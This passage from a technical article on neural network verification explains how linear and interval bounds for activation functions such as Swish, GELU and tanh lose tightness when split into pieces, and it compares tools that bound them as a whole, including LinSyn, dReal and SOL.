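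Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), behaves similarly, and it also contains x only once. On [−2, 2], the combined bounds at x = 0 are 0.365 and 1.561. Softplus is convex, so its lower envelope is the function itself, which is 0.693 at x = 0, and its upper envelope is the chord, which is 1.127 at the same point.

Wilhelm and colleagues plot both functions on this interval and show that the combined bounds are weaker than the envelopes. They attribute this to the dependency problem, which they define as the inability to recognize several occurrences of the same variable. That explanation fits Swish and GELU, for which they find the same weakness on [−3, 3], but not sigmoid or softplus, because the variable appears only once in each of those formulas. A verifier that tracked repeated variables perfectly would still get 0.210 for the sigmoid at zero.

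A built-in rule for sigmoid avoids the nesting inside the sigmoid. But Swish uses the sigmoid as an input to a multiplication, and a linear verifier must still replace the sigmoid with lines before it can finish bounding Swish. Both losses therefore occur in the same calculation.

### Swish with exact coefficients

Paulsen and Wang's example is worth repeating without their rounding. All coefficients below come from unrounded values and have four decimals only for display. The sigmoid lines are

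0.1162x + 0.3567 ≤ s ≤ 0.2208x + 0.5136.

The lower line is the chord. The upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again near x = 0.71. The four planes for the product are

x·s ≥ −1.5s + 0.1824x + 0.2736 (the left plane)

x·s ≥ 5.5s + 0.9959x − 5.4776 (the right plane)

x·s ≤ −1.5s + 0.9959x + 1.4939

x·s ≤ 5.5s + 0.1824x − 1.0033.

The left plane is exact along the left edge of the box and the right plane along the right edge. With the left plane below and the first of the two upper planes above, substituting the sigmoid lines gives

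−0.1488x − 0.4968 ≤ Swish(x) ≤ 0.8216x + 0.9588.

Paulsen and Wang print −0.15x − 0.495 and 0.825x + 0.96, which agrees up to rounding.

The upper line is the chord of Swish. Swish is −0.2736 at the left end and 5.4776 at the right end, and the slope between these points is 5.7513/7 = 0.8216. This is no accident. The gap between the upper plane and the product is

(x + 1.5)(0.9959 − s),

which is zero at the left end of the curve, where x = −1.5, and at the right end, where s = 0.9959. The chord of the sigmoid is exact at both ends too. The combined line therefore meets Swish at both ends, and only one line does that.

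The chord is also the best possible upper line, because any sound line must be at least as high as Swish at both end points and so cannot pass below the chord between them. Paulsen and Wang say that their tool LinSyn, which bounds Swish as a whole, finds a "slightly better upper bound" here. A chord with exact coefficients cannot be improved, so the difference probably comes from rounding or from a slightly different sigmoid line inside auto_LiRPA.

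On the lower side, the gap between the left plane and the product is

(x + 1.5)(s − 0.1824).

The box loss starts at zero and grows as x moves to the right, because both of its factors grow. At x = 5.5 the factors are 7 and 0.8135, and their product is 5.69, the largest loss possible anywhere in the box. The sigmoid line is at 1.73 there, although the sigmoid function never exceeds 1. This overshoot of 0.73 is multiplied by 1.5 and adds another 1.10 to the loss. The total loss is 6.79, so the bound is −1.32 where the true value is 5.48.

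The same multiplication rule gives a perfect upper line and a very poor lower one because the sigmoid is increasing. The curve therefore begins and ends at the two corners where both upper planes are exact, and each lower plane has its largest gap at one of these corners. If the second factor were decreasing, the curve would join the other two corners, and the lower planes would be the tight ones.

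### Two losses that reinforce each other

We can compare lower lines by their height at x = 2, the middle of the interval, because the area under a straight line is the interval's width times that height. By the usual area criterion, the best lower line is therefore the one highest at x = 2. Swish(2) is 1.76, and a single line that bounds Swish as a whole can come within 0.006 of that. This line touches the curve near x = 1.66 and meets it again at the right end.

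The table shows the decomposition's lower bound at x = 2 in four cases. The second column uses the sigmoid's true value, 0.881, for diagnosis only, because a real verifier must bound the sigmoid with lines.

| Lower planes for the product | Sigmoid replaced by lines | Exact sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Left plane only | −0.79 | −0.68 |
| Better of the two planes | −0.25 | 1.36 |

Using the exact sigmoid but keeping the left plane gains 0.11, and adding the right plane but keeping the sigmoid lines gains 0.55. Doing both gains 2.15, more than three times the sum of the separate gains.

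The combined bound is looser because of the coefficients of s in the two planes. At x = 2, the right plane has a box loss of only 0.40, compared with 2.44 for the left plane. But the right plane multiplies any error in s by 5.5. The lower sigmoid line is 0.292 too low at this point, which adds a nesting loss of 1.60. The left plane multiplies the error by only −1.5, and the upper sigmoid line is just 0.074 too high, so its nesting loss is 0.11. Neither plane gives the verifier both a small box loss and a small nesting loss.

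Curved bounds for the sigmoid would not change the second row, and the result at x = 2 would still be −0.25. The right plane uses a lower bound on s, and the chord is already the sigmoid's lower envelope on this interval.

Nor does mixing the planes help at this point. The weighting that Shi and colleagues introduced for the two lower planes produces many different lines, but none of them is higher than −0.25 at x = 2. With a weight of about 0.786 on the left plane, the coefficients of s cancel. The sigmoid lines then play no part at all, and what remains is

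0.3567x − 0.9588,

which is again −0.25 in the middle. All the nesting loss has gone, and the box loss has grown to fill its place.

Paulsen and Wang instead attribute the looseness to approximating the sigmoid by lines. This loses some information about x, so the verifier has partly lost the relation between the two factors by the time it multiplies them. The first row of the table suggests that this is not the whole explanation. With an exact sigmoid, no information about x is lost before the multiplication, yet the left plane still gives −0.68. The multiplication rule itself discards the relation because it uses only the two factors' intervals. Their explanation fits the right plane better, where the sigmoid lines cause 1.60 of the total loss of 2.01.

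### A tie that hides a difference

The left plane is used by convention, although the right plane gives the higher line in the middle. The two planes tie by volume, so Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, chose to "simply adopt the first one".

The two planes tie exactly on volume over the box, because the volume under a plane depends only on its height at the centre of the box (x = 2, s = 0.589), and both planes have height −0.245 there. But at x = 2 the curve passes through s = 0.881, where the left plane is at −0.68 and the right plane is at 1.36. The volume criterion weights all points of the box equally, although no input can reach most of them, so a plane that is optimal for the multiplication may be a poor choice for the activation function that contains it.

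The size of the loss depends on how it is measured. The lower line from the left plane reaches its minimum of −1.32 at the right end of the interval, so the verifier computes [−1.32, 5.48] as the range of Swish. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.49, 5.48], and the true range is [−0.28, 5.48]. The range from the linear bounds is therefore only 18 per cent too wide. But the area between the two lines is 23.8, four times the 5.9 between the chord and the best whole-function lower line. Back-substitution carries the lines themselves to the earlier layers, so measuring only the range can miss most of the loss.

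### When a repeated variable costs nothing

On [1, 3], the sigmoid lies in [0.731, 0.953], and interval arithmetic gives

[1, 3] × [0.731, 0.953] = [0.731, 2.858]

for Swish. These are exactly Swish(1) and Swish(3), and the range is exact even though x appears twice. For positive x, the product grows when either factor grows, and both factors grow with x. The smallest product therefore combines the smallest x with the smallest sigmoid, and a single input, x = 1, produces both.

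Hansen (1997), in *Sharpness in Interval Computations*, turns this observation into a test for rational functions. The program records which end points of the original interval it used at each step, and this record shows whether an end of the computed range is exact. The same method works for Swish because the sigmoid is increasing. On [1, 3], the lower end uses only x = 1 and the upper end uses only x = 3, so both are exact. On [−1.5, 5.5], the upper end uses only x = 5.5 and is exact. The lower end, −1.49, is not exact because it multiplies x = −1.5 by the sigmoid of 5.5, combining values from two different inputs.

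The tightness of the combined bound depends on whether all occurrences of x move the result in the same direction, which they may not do even when the function is monotone. For example, Swish is monotone on [−1.5, −1.4], where it falls from −0.2736 to −0.2769. A verifier that used this fact could compute the exact range from the end points, by the rule for monotone functions that *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* recalls. But for negative x, a larger sigmoid makes the product lower, while a larger x makes it higher. Interval arithmetic combines the worst case for each factor and gives [−0.297, −0.255], which is more than twelve times as wide as the true range.

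Linear bounds are much tighter on this narrow interval, where both lines stay within 0.002 of Swish. The box loss is at most the product of the widths of the two intervals, and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so on an interval of width w the box loss cannot exceed w²/4, whereas the excess of plain interval arithmetic generally shrinks only in proportion to w. In tests on small random networks, Wilhelm and colleagues also found that the error of the relaxations shrank quadratically for most activation functions.

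On wider intervals, the lines can be loose even when the range is exact. On [1, 3], each lower plane, combined with the chord of the sigmoid, gives 1.57 at x = 2. The tangent to Swish at that point is a sound lower line for the whole interval and gives the true value, 1.76. With the left plane, the box loss accounts for 0.15 of the 0.19 difference and the nesting loss for 0.04. With the right plane, they account for 0.07 and 0.12, respectively.

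## Does it matter which formula is used for the same function?

A verifier applies its bounding rules to a formula, so two formulas for the same function can give different bounds. The hyperbolic tangent is a good test case because people have often had to write it in terms of other functions. In 2018, for example, the optimization solver BARON did not support tanh, so its users replaced it with exponentials. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) compares four common ways to do this. The table gives the bounds each one produces on [−1, 1].

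| Formula for tanh(x) | Occurrences of x | Interval range | Curved bounds at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | 4 | [−3.19, 3.19] | −2.12 and 2.12 |
| F2 = (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1) | 2 | [−0.76, 5.63] | −0.58 and 3.01 |
| F3 = 1 − 2/(e²ˣ + 1) | 1 | [−0.76, 0.76] | −0.58 and 0.58 |
| F4 = (1 − e⁻²ˣ)/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) | 2 | [−5.63, 0.76] | −3.01 and 0.58 |
| Envelope of tanh | – | [−0.76, 0.76] | −0.05 and 0.05 |

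The true range is [−0.762, 0.762]. In F2, e²ˣ lies in [0.135, 7.389], so the numerator lies in [−0.865, 6.389] and the denominator in [1.135, 8.389]. The lower end of the quotient is −0.865/1.135 = −0.762, which is exact because both numbers come from x = −1. The upper end is 6.389/1.135 = 5.63, which is too high because it combines the numerator at x = 1 with the denominator at x = −1. The same kind of mismatch makes F4 loose at the lower end, since F4(x) = −F2(−x), and F1 loose at both ends.

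F3 is the only one of the four formulas in which x appears only once, so Moore's theorem guarantees that interval arithmetic gives its exact range. The fraction 2/(e²ˣ + 1) lies in [0.238, 1.762], and subtracting it from 1 gives [−0.762, 0.762].

The other three formulas, F1, F2 and F4, give ranges of the same width, e² − 1, or about 6.39, even though x appears four times in F1 and only twice in F2 and F4. The number of occurrences therefore does not by itself determine how tight the range is. On an interval [−a, a] the width is e²ᵃ − 1, which grows exponentially with a, while the true range of tanh is never wider than 2.

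The last column applies McCormick's composition and product rules, treating division as multiplication by a reciprocal. F3 again gives the tightest bounds, but at zero they are more than ten times as far apart as the envelope's. Because x appears only once in F3, this difference is the nesting loss.

### Solving over the inputs only

Schweidtmann and Mitsos studied optimization rather than verification. They wanted to find the input that minimizes a trained network's output and prove that no other input does noticeably better. Their solver, MAiNGO, uses branch-and-bound, which splits the input region and discards every part whose lower bound is too high to improve on the best value found. Loose bounds slow the solver because it has to split the region further before it can discard parts of it.

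The "peaks" problem uses a network with one hidden layer of 47 tanh neurons, trained on 500 samples of a two-variable test function with several local minima. In the fermentation problem, a small network predicts the concentration of gluconic acid from three process conditions, and the solver maximizes the yield. The compressor problem combines two networks, each with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, to find the cheapest way to divide an air flow between two machines. The time limit was 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). MAiNGO treated only the inputs as variables, while BARON also had a variable for each intermediate quantity in the network.

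| Seconds | Peaks, MAiNGO | Fermentation, MAiNGO | Compressor, MAiNGO | Peaks, BARON | Fermentation, BARON | Compressor, BARON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 18.61 | 1,100 | crash | 1,727 | 14.38 | over limit |
| F2 | 23.06 | 13,970 | crash | 387 | 0.44 | 25.02 |
| F3 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 21.08 | 0.56 | over limit |
| F4 | 10.50 | 11.50 | crash | over limit | 0.48 | over limit |
| Envelope | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.23 | – | – | – |

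With MAiNGO, F3 beats the other formulas on every problem by a factor of at least 12, and the envelope beats F3. The envelope reduces iterations more than running time. On peaks, it needed 207 iterations compared with 933 for F3, but only about half of that saving carries over to the running time, perhaps because the solver must find the envelope's tangent points numerically.

The times for the remaining formulas are harder to interpret. On the fermentation problem, F2 took almost 13 times as long as F1 although it needed fewer iterations (49 million against 61 million), so looseness cannot explain that difference. F4 needed only 11,021 iterations, even though it is the mirror image of F2. This is probably because F2 is loose above and F4 is loose below, and which side matters depends on the signs of the network's weights. Those signs are partly arbitrary. Because tanh is odd, flipping the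 signs of a hidden neuron's constant term and of all weights into and out of the neuron leaves the network's output unchanged but swaps the roles of F2 and F4.

Schweidtmann and Mitsos trace the crashes to overflow in the library that computes the intervals. The exponential growth in width would produce this overflow in a network with two hidden layers. If a neuron in the first layer has the input interval [−5, 5], F2 gives an upper bound of about 22,000 for its output, although the true maximum is just under 1. A neuron in the second layer that receives this value with weight 1 then requires computing e⁴⁴⁰⁰⁰, but double precision overflows near e⁷¹⁰. F3 prevents this by keeping every tanh output between −1 and 1.

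### BARON's different ranking

BARON was not consistently faster with F3. F3 was the fastest formula on peaks, but on the fermentation problem only F1 was slower, and on the compressor problem BARON finished only with F2. Schweidtmann and Mitsos conclude that BARON's times do not seem to follow directly from the tightness of the McCormick bounds.

One plausible reason is that a variable for each intermediate quantity preserves some of the dependency. If v stands for e²ˣ and y for the result, F2 becomes the equation

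y · (v + 1) = v − 1,

in which the numerator and the denominator contain the same v. The solver can use this equation as a constraint and can also split the interval of v. The repeated exponential that spoils the range of F2 then does less harm.

Three problems are weak evidence for ranking the formulas in BARON, whose solution times were erratic even with F3 alone. In a further test on peaks, it did not finish within the time limit for networks of 60 and 80 neurons but did well on one with 700. The formula still matters to such a solver. On the compressor problem, BARON took 25 seconds with one formula and had no answer after 28 hours with another. Linear bound propagation is closer to MAiNGO's method, since it also composes bounds step by step without adding the intermediate quantities as unknowns. The case for F3 is therefore fairly strong for a verifier of that kind.

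### Functions with no single-use formula

Rewriting works well for tanh because the two exponentials in F2 can be merged into one. In Swish, x multiplies a function of x, and no standard identity merges the two.

There is reason to expect that no formula for Swish or GELU uses the input only once. A single-use formula in one variable is a chain of steps, each applying one function to the previous result. Many common steps are monotone, including adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, exp, ln, tanh, sigmoid, erf, and the reciprocal on an interval that excludes zero. A chain of monotone steps is also monotone, but Swish and GELU fall and then rise. A single-use formula for either would therefore need a non-monotone step, such as a square, an absolute value or a cosine. Nothing rules out such a formula in principle, but none is evident.

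Some rewritings of Swish change the interval range and leave the linear bounds alone. Since sigmoid(x) = ½(1 + tanh(x/2)),

Swish(x) = x/2 + (x/2) · tanh(x/2).

On [−1.5, 5.5], interval arithmetic gives [−2.50, 5.48] for this formula, against [−1.49, 5.48] for x · sigmoid(x). The extra occurrence of x widens the range. A linear verifier gets equally tight bounds from both formulas, because the McCormick planes for a product stay the same when one factor is shifted or rescaled, and the added x/2 remains in symbolic form. The box loss remains as long as the verifier multiplies x by some version of the sigmoid.

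### The tanh and erf forms of GELU

The exact form of GELU, ½x(1 + erf(x/√2)), uses x twice and has two nonlinear steps, erf and a product. The nine-step graph of the tanh form uses x four times and has four nonlinear steps. It would use x three times with a rule for cubes, and five times if x³ were computed only by multiplication.

On [−1, 3], for example, the graph computes x³ as x · x² from the intervals [−1, 3] and [0, 9], which gives [−9, 27] instead of the true range [−1, 27]. The lower bound on the factor that multiplies x is then 0.096, although its true minimum is 0.159. This doesn't change the interval range of GELU, whose lower end is about −1.00 with either form, because interval arithmetic pairs x = −1 with the upper end of the factor. But the McCormick planes depend on the ranges of both x and the factor, and the tanh form gives the factor a wider range. The exact form should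 therefore give tighter bounds if the verifier has good linear bounds for erf.

That does not make the two formulas interchangeable, because, unlike the four for tanh, they are not equal. The documentation for *Gelu* in ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks, lists the value at x = 1 as 0.84134 for the erf form and 0.84119 for the tanh form. At x = 3 the tanh form is larger by about 0.0004, so neither function bounds the other. A proof about one applies to the other only if someone has also bounded the difference between them and widened the bounds at every GELU step to include it.

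Software sometimes substitutes one GELU formula for the other. A user named huenwei-arch reported that TVM, a compiler for machine learning models, ignored the setting that selects the tanh form and always used erf. TorchLean could have the reverse mismatch, because its GELU rule is based on the tanh formula. According to LeanDojo's *GELU Operator Bounds*, that rule estimates the range from the end points and a fixed estimate of the critical point, so it is not proved to enclose even the tanh form.

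### Automatic rewriting

The search for a good formula can be automated. *Combining E-Graphs with Abstract Interpretation* (Coward, Constantinides and Drane, 2022) uses an e-graph, a data structure that stores many expressions compactly by grouping equal ones into classes. Rewrite rules add new expressions to the e-graph. Each class has one interval, the intersection of the intervals computed from all its members, which is valid because the members are equal. Tighter intervals allow more rewriting because they can prove conditions that some rules require, such as that a denominator is never zero.

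For x in [0, 1] and y in [1, 2], they give three equal expressions:

1 − 2y/(x + y), with the interval [−3, 1/3]

(x − y)/(x + y), with the interval [−2, 0]

2x/(x + y) − 1, with the interval [−1, 1]

The intersection is [−1, 0], the exact range, although none of the three formulas gives it alone.

One of their rules turns a/b into 1 + (a − b)/b if the interval for b excludes zero. In F2, a − b is −2, so the rule produces F3. F4 needs a second step. With q standing for e⁻²ˣ, the rule gives 1 − 2q/(1 + q), and dividing the fraction's numerator and denominator by q gives 1 − 2/(1/q + 1), in which q appears only once.

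Coward and colleagues tested the method with 39 rules on 40 benchmark expressions from numerical computing. On average, it reduced the interval to 85 per cent of the width given by direct evaluation, a modest gain, though in a number of cases it removed almost all of the width. The benchmarks are short formulas, not networks. *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2025) explains that the rules may never run out of new expressions, so applications often stop the search at a time limit.

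This method improves intervals, not lines, so a linear verifier would need an extension of it. Lines from equivalent formulas are all valid bounds on the same function, but intersecting them does not give a single better line. Back-substitution would have to use one of them or a weighted average, as it does with the two lower McCormick planes.

### The formula in the exported file

The person who runs the verifier may not have chosen the formula. Verifiers commonly read networks from ONNX files, which store a graph of standard operators. The list of operators comes in numbered versions called opsets, and GELU was added only in opset 20, so an exporter that targets an earlier opset has to split the function. Debian's *TestOperators.test_gelu.expect*, an archived test file from PyTorch 1.13, shows the expected result for opset 14, which is the erf form in five separate steps. A verifier that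 looks up a dedicated GELU rule by operator name will then find no match.

Newer ONNX opsets include more activation functions as single operators. *Swish* dates from opset 24, and *SwiGLU* uses opset 28. Each comes with a definition in simpler operators for tools that do not support it directly. Swish is defined as a sigmoid followed by a multiplication, so a verifier that relies on this definition gets the loose bounds that come from splitting the function.

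A tool can also recognize a function from the operations it was split into. ONNX Runtime's *Fuse Gelu pattern into a QNN Gelu Node* describes a change that detects the sequence of division, erf, addition and multiplication and replaces it with a single GELU operation. The change was meant to improve speed on hardware that supports GELU but not erf. A verifier could use the same kind of pattern matching to apply a tighter bound.

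The same trained model can reach a verifier in different forms depending on the export settings. According to PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025), the user can choose the opset or leave it at a default, supply custom decompositions for individual operators, and switch off a graph optimization that is on by default. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a proposed standard for stating verification problems, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) keep the property independent of the graph's internal structure so that nobody has to rewrite it after a new export. The bound may still change. They also call for recording the ONNX version in every verification task, which is sometimes not done now. This matters when comparing verifiers on Swish or GELU networks, because a difference in certified share could come from the export rather than the verifiers.

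Export can also change the network, so a proof about the exported version may not hold for the original. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, use the term "semantic drift" for mismatches that arise when a tool converts the trained program into the graph that a verifier reads. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that most publications assume that a guarantee for the exported network also holds for the original. Even the exported file does not determine every digit of the output, because ONNX does not necessarily prescribe the order of arithmetic operations, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes, and a different order can change the rounding. F2 and F3 are also equal only in real arithmetic, so a verifier that replaces one with the other proves its bound for exact arithmetic and must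 allow separately for the rounding of the formula that the computer runs.

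## How can an activation function be bounded as a whole?

A new export can change the formula for Swish but not its curve, so bounds derived from the curve are the same for every formula. They also avoid the box loss and the nesting loss because the function is not split. The difficulty is finding the bounding lines and proving them sound for any interval that may occur. An expert can do this with calculus, once per function, or a program can do it for almost any function while the verifier runs.

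### The envelopes of Swish and GELU

Wilhelm and colleagues took the calculus route. With s for sigmoid(x), the first two derivatives of Swish are

Swish′(x) = s + x·s(1 − s)

Swish″(x) = s(1 − s)(2 − x·tanh(x/2)).

Since s(1 − s) is always positive, the curvature changes sign where x·tanh(x/2) = 2, at x ≈ ±2.399. The second derivative of GELU is (2 − x²)φ(x), where φ is the normal density, so its curvature changes sign at x = ±√2.

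Suppose that the interval [l, u] contains both of these inflection points. Between them the function is convex, so the lower envelope there is the curve itself, at least in the middle. Towards the right end the curve is concave, so the envelope leaves it at some point p and runs straight to the end point (u, f(u)). The straight part stays below the curve only if it leaves along the tangent, so p must satisfy

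f′(p) = (f(u) − f(p))/(u − p).

A matching equation gives the tangent point on the left. Neither equation has a closed-form solution, but bisection can always solve them. At the function's minimum, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is positive. At the right inflection point, the left-hand side is at least as large as the right-hand side, because the curve is concave from there on, so a solution must lie between these two points.

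For GELU on [−3, 3], solving one equation gives both tangent points. Because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, the two points mirror each other on a symmetric interval. Here they lie at about ±0.976, and the straight parts have slopes of 1.077 on the right and −0.077 on the left.

The upper envelope is the chord. Beyond x ≈ 1.28, the slope of Swish exceeds 1, while a chord that starts at or below zero always has a slope below 1, so the curve drops faster than the chord as x decreases from the right end point. To the left of the minimum, the curve falls while the chord rises. Between the minimum and x ≈ 1.28, the curve is convex and cannot cross the chord. The same argument works for GELU.

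Wilhelm and colleagues justify the chord more briefly, by noting that the function falls and then rises. Their conclusion is correct, but that reason alone is not sufficient. The first factor of SiTU, 4 tanh(g/4) · sigmoid(g), also falls and then rises, but it levels off near 4, so its chord can lie below it. On [−5, 20], the chord is 2.07 at g = 8, where the function is 3.85.

### The best lower line on [−1.5, 5.5]

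This interval contains only the right inflection point, so Swish is convex up to 2.399 and concave after that. The lower envelope has one tangent point, which solves

Swish′(p) = (5.4776 − Swish(p))/(5.5 − p).

At p = 1.5, the left-hand side is 1.041 and the right-hand side 1.063. At p = 1.8, they are 1.077 and 1.063. Bisection gives p ≈ 1.661, where both sides are 1.0632. The envelope follows Swish from −1.5 to 1.661 and then the line

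1.0632x − 0.3702.

The search should stop slightly to the left of p, where the tangent ends below the curve at x = 5.5 and is therefore still sound. The tangent at 1.67 would be unsound because it would end about 0.004 above the curve.

A linear verifier can't use the bent envelope, so it must choose one line below it. Biktairov and Deshmukh prove in *SOL* that a sound line leaves the least area between itself and the function exactly when it touches the envelope at the centre of the interval. This is because the area depends only on the line's height at the centre, and no sound line can be above the envelope there. Here the centre is x = 2, which lies on the straight part of the envelope, so the best line is 1.0632x − 0.3702. If the centre lies on a curved part, the best line is the tangent at the centre. For GELU on [−3, 3], that tangent is x/2.

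### What a hand-written rule costs

The tangent equation is the easy part of writing a rule. The rule must also cover every position of the interval relative to the inflection points, and an argument that holds for most intervals can fail for others. On [1, 6], for example, the chord is not a sound upper bound for Swish. At x = 3.6 it lies 0.04 below the curve, and the correct envelope is a line from the left end that touches the curve near that point. Testing the chord only on intervals that contain zero would not reveal the error.

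Paulsen and Wang, in *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, call the work "tedious, potentially error-prone" and note that proving the result sound takes an expert. A sound rule can also be loose. In their LinSyn paper, they mention that one group nearly tripled the precision of the existing bounds for sigmoid and tanh just by choosing better lines. Kern and colleagues show an interval on which α-CROWN's starting lines for tanh enclose an area of 7.48, although 4.54 is possible. They found similar cases for α-CROWN's GELU rule.

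The extra computing time is a smaller burden. Wilhelm and colleagues timed how long it takes to calculate the lower and upper bounds, with their slopes, at a single point of [−3, 3]. For Swish, the envelope took 1.41 microseconds and the bounds composed from pieces took 0.189. For GELU, the times were 249 and 135 microseconds. They attribute the difference to solving the tangent equations. GELU is slow with both methods, probably because of erf.

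The envelope for Swish thus takes about seven times as long, but the absolute time is short. The CIFAR-10 image classifiers in the LinSyn experiments have 5,376 neurons. In a network of that size, one evaluation per neuron would take about 8 milliseconds for Swish and 1.3 seconds for GELU. Wilhelm and colleagues consider the extra time small compared with the other work an optimization solver does.

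### LinSyn: guess a line, then prove it

LinSyn replaces the expert with a search that needs only the function's definition and the interval. The search first looks for a line that is tight and almost sound, then makes it sound. Paulsen and Wang considered finding the tightest sound line in a single step, but this was very slow.

For a lower line, the procedure is as follows:

1. Evaluate the function at evenly spaced points of the interval.
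2. Find the line with the greatest area under it that stays at or below the function at those points. The area is a linear function of the slope and the offset, and each point gives one linear inequality, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.
3. Estimate how far the line rises above the function between the points, using a local optimizer.
4. Shift the line down by that amount plus a small margin.
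5. Ask the solver dReal to prove the shifted line sound. If it fails, shift the line down a little more and ask again.

As an example, we sample Swish on [−1.5, 5.5] at eight points, one unit apart. The points at 1.5 and 5.5 determine the linear program's solution, the line 1.0628x − 0.3679. Between those points, the line is above the curve by at most 0.0016, near x = 1.66, so we shift it down to 1.0628x − 0.3695. At the centre of the interval, the shifted line is less than 0.0002 below the best possible line, even though the linear program used only these samples and no information about where Swish changes curvature.

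The local optimizer in step 3, L-BFGS-B, follows the slope of the error downhill from a good starting sample. It can stop at the wrong minimum, so its estimate isn't guaranteed to be correct. Paulsen and Wang use it because activation functions have few local minima and because a failed call to dReal is slow. Its estimate is typically within 10⁻⁸ of the true value. A wrong estimate slows LinSyn down but cannot make the final line unsound, because LinSyn returns a line only after dReal has confirmed it.

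The same steps work for functions of several inputs, with planes in place of lines. Paulsen and Wang report that the whole process usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds. At that speed, bounding 5,376 neurons one after another could take up to 54 seconds, but the program can bound several in parallel.

### Why the shift must include dReal's tolerance

dReal decides whether formulas with functions such as exp and tanh have solutions in the real numbers. To prove a lower line sound, LinSyn asks for a counterexample, meaning an x at which the gap f(x) − line(x) is negative. No program can answer such questions exactly for all computable functions. dReal therefore answers a slightly weaker one: is there an x at which the gap is at most δ? Here δ is a small positive number that the user chooses.

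dReal computes an interval for the gap over the whole input interval. If the gap's lower bound is greater than δ, no such x exists, and the line is sound. Otherwise dReal splits the input interval and repeats the check on each part. It stops when it has excluded every part, or when a part it cannot exclude is narrower than a limit tied to δ, in which case it returns that part as a possible solution. So "no solution" proves that the line is sound, but a reported solution may be a false alarm.

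A line with the least area touches the curve or one of its end points. The gap there is 0, which is less than δ, so dReal reports a solution even though the line is sound. Splitting cannot help, because the relaxed question has a solution at that point. The line must therefore leave a gap of more than δ everywhere. LinSyn uses δ = 10⁻⁷ and adds 2δ to the shift, plus 10⁻⁶ for the optimizer's error. Each further attempt adds another 10⁻⁶. On [−1.5, 5.5] the first margin increases the area between the lines by less than 0.00001, out of about 5.9. A smaller δ would permit a tighter line, but the proof would generally take longer.

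dReal itself works through the formula one operation at a time with interval arithmetic. The dependency problem therefore returns inside the proof, but splitting overcomes it cheaply because an activation function has only one or two inputs. A whole image classifier has hundreds or thousands of them, and splitting in that many dimensions is far more expensive.

### A steepness limit instead of a solver

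Biktairov and Deshmukh avoid the solver by using a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how steep the function can be, such as 1.1 for Swish. If neither the curve nor a lower line is steeper than L, the gap between them can shrink by at most 2Lw from the midpoint of a cell to its edge, where w is half the cell's width. A gap of 2Lw at the midpoint is therefore enough to keep the line from crossing the curve within the cell.

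This test alone would need roughly 7,700 cells, each about 0.0009 wide, to keep the shift below 0.001 for Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]. The program SOL therefore also uses a limit on how fast the slope changes. Near a point of contact, the line and the curve have almost the same slope, so the gap can change only in proportion to w². With ½ as the limit for Swish, a cell centred on the point of contact can be about 0.13 wide. SOL starts with wide cells, solves LinSyn's linear program on their midpoints, and splits only the cells that would force too large a shift.

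Unlike LinSyn, SOL guarantees how close its line is to the optimum. The line through the samples is at least as tight as the best sound line, and the shifted line is sound, so the optimal tightness lies between theirs. Biktairov and Deshmukh tested both programs on random intervals within [−3, 3] for GELU, Swish and the sigmoid-like Log Log function. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, SOL's lines were ten times closer to the optimum than LinSyn's, and SOL took a third of the time.

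The other way to save time is to do the proofs in advance. The example-guided method of Paulsen and Wang divides the possible pairs of interval endpoints into cells and trains a small model for each cell to predict a good tangent point. A single precomputed shift makes the tangent line sound for every interval in the cell. During verification, the program only has to look up the cell and evaluate its model.

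One shift has to cover the worst interval in its cell, which can loosen the bound for the others. For Mish, one cell contains all intervals that start between −9 and −8 and end between −1 and 0. Kern and colleagues show a case from this cell in which the tangent line is nearly right, but the common shift makes it much looser. In another case, the shift is small and the predicted tangent point is poor. Outside the prepared range, which is [−10, 10] in the published program, the method uses decomposition instead.

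### The least-area line can be the wrong line

All these programs look for the line with the least area, which can be a bad choice for the network, as it was for ReLU in the toy example. On [−1.5, 5.5], the least-area line, 1.0632x − 0.3702, drops to −1.97 at the left end. The line from the split formula never drops below −1.32, and the flat line at −0.2785 matches the minimum of Swish exactly. The least-area line would therefore be the worst of the three if the verifier only needed the range of this neuron.

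The ranking changes when the rest of the network also depends on the neuron's input, z. For instance, a residual connection carries z past the activation function and adds it back later. The table gives the lower bound from each line for three expressions the verifier might have to bound.

| Expression | Split line | Least-area line | Flat line | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(z) | −1.32 | −1.97 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
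| Swish(z) − z/2 | −4.07 | −1.22 | −3.03 | 0 |
| Swish(z) − z | −6.82 | −0.47 | −5.78 | −0.28 |

The terms in z partly cancel, and the interval's width multiplies the remaining slope. In Swish(z) − z, the line with the least area leaves a slope of only 0.06, while the flat line leaves a slope of −1. A line whose slope matches the subtracted term leaves a slope of zero and gives the true minimum in every row. The matching lines are −0.2785, z/2 and z − 0.2785.

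The verifier cannot determine the matching slope directly, because the coefficient of z depends on the lines the verifier chooses in later layers and on other neurons that share the same inputs. The coefficient also differs between rival classes. The least-area line is a reasonable compromise when nothing is known about the coefficient, but computing that line very precisely helps little. When Biktairov and Deshmukh tightened SOL's tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷, the bounds on the networks' outputs improved by less than 1 per cent.

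A curved bound would make the choice of slope less critical. *BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) uses polynomials instead of lines and finds the best quadratic below ReLU with a small linear program. On [−2, 2] this quadratic is x(x + 2)/4, and the area between it and ReLU is 0.67, compared with 2 for the best line. But substituting one quadratic into another doubles the degree at each layer, and the method covers only ReLU.

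### Choosing the slope for the network

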